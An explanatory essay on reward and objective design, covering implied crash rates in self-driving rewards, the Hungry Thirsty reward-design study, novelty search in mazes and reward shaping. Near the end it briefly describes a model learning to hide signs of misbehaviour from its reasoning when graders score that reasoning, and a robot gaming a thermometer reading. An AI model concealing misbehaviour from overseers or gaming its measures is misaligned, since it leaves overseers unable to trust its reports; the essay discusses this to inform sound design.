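
Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and closely examined the rewards in ten. Only one of the ten described its training problem in full, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could then estimate the total reward for a whole journey for nine of the ten publications.

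The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway through its journey. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. If a full journey earns 100 points and the penalty for crashing is 20, a car that crashes halfway gets 30 points, or 50 without the penalty, while a parked car gets none.

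They also calculated how often a car could crash before its reward fell below that of a parked car. Let p be the share of journeys that succeed, and suppose the rest end in a crash halfway. Driving and parking are equally good when

reward for parking = p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

Solving this for p gives a distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the journey

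Here p / (1 − p) is the number of successful journeys per crash, and 0.5 adds the half journey before the crash. Suppose success earns 100 points, parking earns 0, and a crash halfway leaves the car with −900. Then p is 0.9, or nine successful journeys per crash. If each journey is 10 km long, driving earns more than parking on average as long as the car travels more than 95 km per crash. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to lower the total for a crash to about −10 million points.

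For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers of various ages travel per police-reported crash. They roughly estimated the same figure for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would have been acceptable.

One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and the figure for the drunk driver could be wrong by a large factor. But it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 2,000, and the other rewards were further off.

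A car that has only begun to learn to drive crashes constantly, so a heavy crash penalty may teach it never to move, just as a heavy penalty on energy teaches a walking robot to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. That would justify a low penalty early in training but not at the end.

Each of the nine rewards implied an acceptable crash rate, but probably nobody chose that rate. Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the trained car behaved well enough. They could do this without working out the crash rate their reward implied.

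One way to make the decision visible is to express every term in money, because a property left out of the score then has a price of zero dollars. Government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a journey is worth $20 to everyone concerned and a fatal crash is the only cost, driving scores higher than not driving as long as fewer than one journey in 580,000 ends in a death. People can see that rate and argue that it is too high or too low.

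### Choosing and being answerable

The argument that leaving a property out is a design choice fails for properties the designer never thought of, because nobody can choose how much of a property to give up without having thought of it. Some of Layzell's evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a nearby soldering iron. He had no reason to think of the iron, so it would be odd to say that he chose an oscillator that needed one, even though in one sense he could have given independence from it a weight above zero by unplugging it during some of the tests.

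People can still be responsible for things they didn't choose. A driver who pulls out without looking and hits a cyclist didn't choose to hit them, but is to blame for not looking. For a designer, looking means asking who the finished system will affect and testing it before anyone relies on it. How much testing is reasonable depends on what could go wrong and how hard it would be to find out, so a car for public roads needs much more than a circuit that will never leave the laboratory.

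By this standard, ignorance would be a poor excuse for most omissions from a driving objective. Knox and colleagues list collisions, journey time, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Most of these would occur to anyone who has ridden in a car. The crash-rate calculation takes a few imagined journeys and some arithmetic, so a company that put such a car on the road could hardly claim the check was too difficult.

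If a designer sees what happened to a property left out of the objective and uses the result anyway, the omission becomes a choice, even if it began as an oversight. When people objected to spare bricks in his LEGO structures, Funes could have penalised the bricks strongly, but he preferred to keep them available to the search.

A designer who works by trial and error may notice an omission, but only if its effects show up in the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the policies they inspected along the way. Designers could then miss a property that gets worse late in training. Knox and colleagues also point out that people may use a reward in situations where nobody has tested it.

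The people harmed by an omission may have had no say in it. Pedestrians and residents have an interest in how a car drives, but they don't write its reward. Some methods train many policies and leave the weight on each property open until afterwards, so that a city or a taxi company could set it. The operator could then put more weight on fuel when its price rises, without retraining the car. These methods help only with properties that the designer thought to measure.

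### Endless properties

A driving reward also leaves out properties such as the number of left turns and the average compass heading. If every omission were a choice, the reward's designer would have made infinitely many choices, and we would learn very little from calling something a choice.

A designer can ignore most of these properties because either few people care about them or the search can't change them. The colour of the car matters to its owner, but a driving policy can't change it. A policy can change the number of left turns, but few people care about the number in itself. Sharp braking matters to the passengers, and training can make it better or worse, so a designer has to deal with it. When it's unclear whether the search can change a property, recording it in a few trial candidates will show whether it varies.

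A shorter list can still have gaps, which is one reason *AI Safety Gridworlds* favours a general heuristic against side effects. But using the heuristic also requires design choices. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the agent represents the room and measures change. If the agent tracks the position of each blade, a penalty for change may give it a reason to stop the fan, but it has no such reason if it records only that the fan is on. The designer no longer has to think of the fan, but has to choose a description of the room that makes the penalty work as intended for fans and everything else nobody thought of.

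### Relying on the environment

A designer may also leave a property out because something else will take care of it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) contains a simple example, a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

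This measure of success ignores thirst, so one more meal would raise the score no matter how thirsty the agent became to get it. But that trade-off never arises in the gridworld, because the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. An agent that does the task well therefore goes to the water whenever it is thirsty. The premise that a weight of zero fixes an exchange rate is true of the score, but that rate doesn't determine what the search will produce.

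If someone changed the rules so that a thirsty agent could eat, the best policy would be to stay at the food and never drink. A designer who wanted the agent to drink, but left drinking out of the objective because the old rule made it necessary, would have chosen to rely on that rule staying in place, not to give up water. A designer can also rely on the search method, as when an engineer picks a training algorithm that tends to produce smooth control and leaves smoothness out of the objective.

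Reliance can be accidental too. No one decided that Thompson's evolved circuit should depend on one chip, but it did because he tested it on one chip. The test for both deliberate and accidental reliance is to change the condition and see whether the property survives.

A machine that interprets a missing term also has to allow for this case. If it assumed that thirst was left out because nobody cared about it, it would still drink under the old rule, so the mistake would stay hidden until the rule changed.

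### Searching without the goal

Sometimes a designer leaves out the very thing the search is for. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual score would be how close the robot finishes to the goal. Their alternative, novelty search, scores a robot by how far it finishes from where other robots have finished:

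novelty = average distance to the k nearest earlier results

The search kept an archive of unusual results from earlier in the run. It scored each robot's novelty as the average squared distance from its finishing point to those of its k nearest predecessors, and didn't use the distance to the goal. With k at 2, a robot that finishes 1 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors has a novelty of 5, while one that finishes 10 and 12 units away has a novelty of 122.

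Both methods used the same algorithm, which starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections. Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores. In the two enclosed mazes, each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
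| Hard maze, runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, closeness to the goal guided the search no better than random numbers. The maze has dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first leads away from the goal. Suppose a dead end lies 30 units from the goal and the correct route passes a point 80 units away. A robot that gets only as far as that point scores worse than one stuck in the dead end, so the search discards the robot on the correct route. Under novelty search, robots that finish in the dead end score poorly once a few others have finished there, and the first robot to reach a new stretch of the route scores well.

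Lehman and Stanley cared about the goal. Their program checked every robot against it to decide when to stop, and they chose to describe a robot's behaviour by where it finished because what mattered was reaching a place, not how the robot moved. They gave the goal a weight of zero in the ranking because they thought this might be a better way to reach it. Their omission was clearly a choice, and it shows that a designer can set a property's weight to zero without being willing to give the property up.

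Novelty search also relied on the maze's outer walls. Without them, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs. In the enclosed maze, robots ran out of new places to finish unless they learned to get past walls. Scoring closeness to the goal instead of novelty did no better in the open maze.

Novelty search also produced smaller networks, although neither score included size. In the medium maze, its solutions had about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for the search that scored closeness.

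Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, looked for the same effect in pictures. They used Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by picking the ones they like and can continue from images others have bred. One line of images led to a skull in 74 generations, through shapes that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which someone aiming for a skull probably wouldn't have picked.

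Woolley and Stanley took six images that visitors had already bred and made each one the target of an automatic search with the same algorithm. The search needed much larger networks than the originals to reproduce the simpler images, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones. They argue that the algorithm can't be the cause, since it had produced all six images before.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because the automatic search not only had a target but also replaced human judgement with a formula. The visitors could have ended up with any of a vast number of appealing images, whereas the automatic search had to find a particular one. If the visitors started again, they would probably not arrive at the same skull either. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a finished image is a poor guide to the steps that lead to it, but weaker evidence that someone who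 wants a particular image should stop aiming for it.

### What an added term can cost

Adding a term to an objective can also be a mistake, because many of the terms designers add are about means rather than ends. In 13 of the 19 driving publications, the objective clearly rewarded some way of driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, and rewarding them, which researchers call reward shaping, can speed up learning. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. One team reported that its racing car failed to take the best line partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

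A term for something people want in its own right is different. A penalty for fuel use could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if fuel and collisions are both weighted correctly, the penalty for a collision far outweighs the penalty for the fuel. Trading some of one for the other then improves the overall result. A designer who has already scored collisions, comfort and journey time properly therefore has good reason to leave out lane position.

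Even a term for an end goal can be hard to get right. If progress towards the destination is scored as the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, the same as a car that completes half of its journeys and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. Terms can also overlap. If one penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the car counts twice.

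Each new term also needs a weight, and a weight that works in one project may fail in another. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty with rewards made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, either the learning rate or the discount factor (which determines how much later rewards count), and ranked the rewards again.

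The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One reward led to about 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8.

Each reward's rank came from an average of ten agents, and chance variation between agents would lower the correlations even if the true order of the rewards stayed the same. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and the differences remained. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 handwritten rewards and found little or no correlation between most pairs of algorithms. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 was the plain measure of the task, which gives 1 point for each step without hunger and nothing for thirst.

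Thirty students and researchers with experience of reinforcement learning wrote those rewards. They could have used the plain measure, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% added something to it. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the 22 people whose rewards could be compared, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

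Most of them ranked the four situations by desirability. One person gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. With these values, an agent can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking for ever, though no single number looks absurd. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent becomes thirsty just after its first meal. The walk there earns 2.7, the meal earns 1, and the walk back loses 9. The total is −5.3 over 19 steps, compared with 5.7 for drinking the whole time. With the plain measure, the trip earns 1 and staying at the water earns nothing.

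Hungry Thirsty is a single small task with a known measure of success, so it was possible to tell that the extra terms were unnecessary. Driving has no such measure, so a designer can't simply cut a driving reward down to its essential terms. An engineer who borrows a published reward can still expect its weights to suit the original algorithm better than a new one.

### Keeping a property informative

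A designer may also leave a property unscored to learn from it. Suppose an engineer monitors the temperature of a robot's motor because it rises when a joint jams. If the score penalises high thermometer readings, the search may find a movement that lowers the reading by fanning the thermometer while the joint stays jammed, so the engineer loses the warning.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from the automated graders that score its work. OpenAI does this because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to leave signs of misbehaviour out of that reasoning.

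The property can still change when it is left unscored. As the robot learns to move faster, the motor may run hotter even with healthy joints, and the old warning temperature will then no longer indicate the same joint condition. The engineer has to keep checking the joints when motors run hot to know how well the reading indicates their condition.
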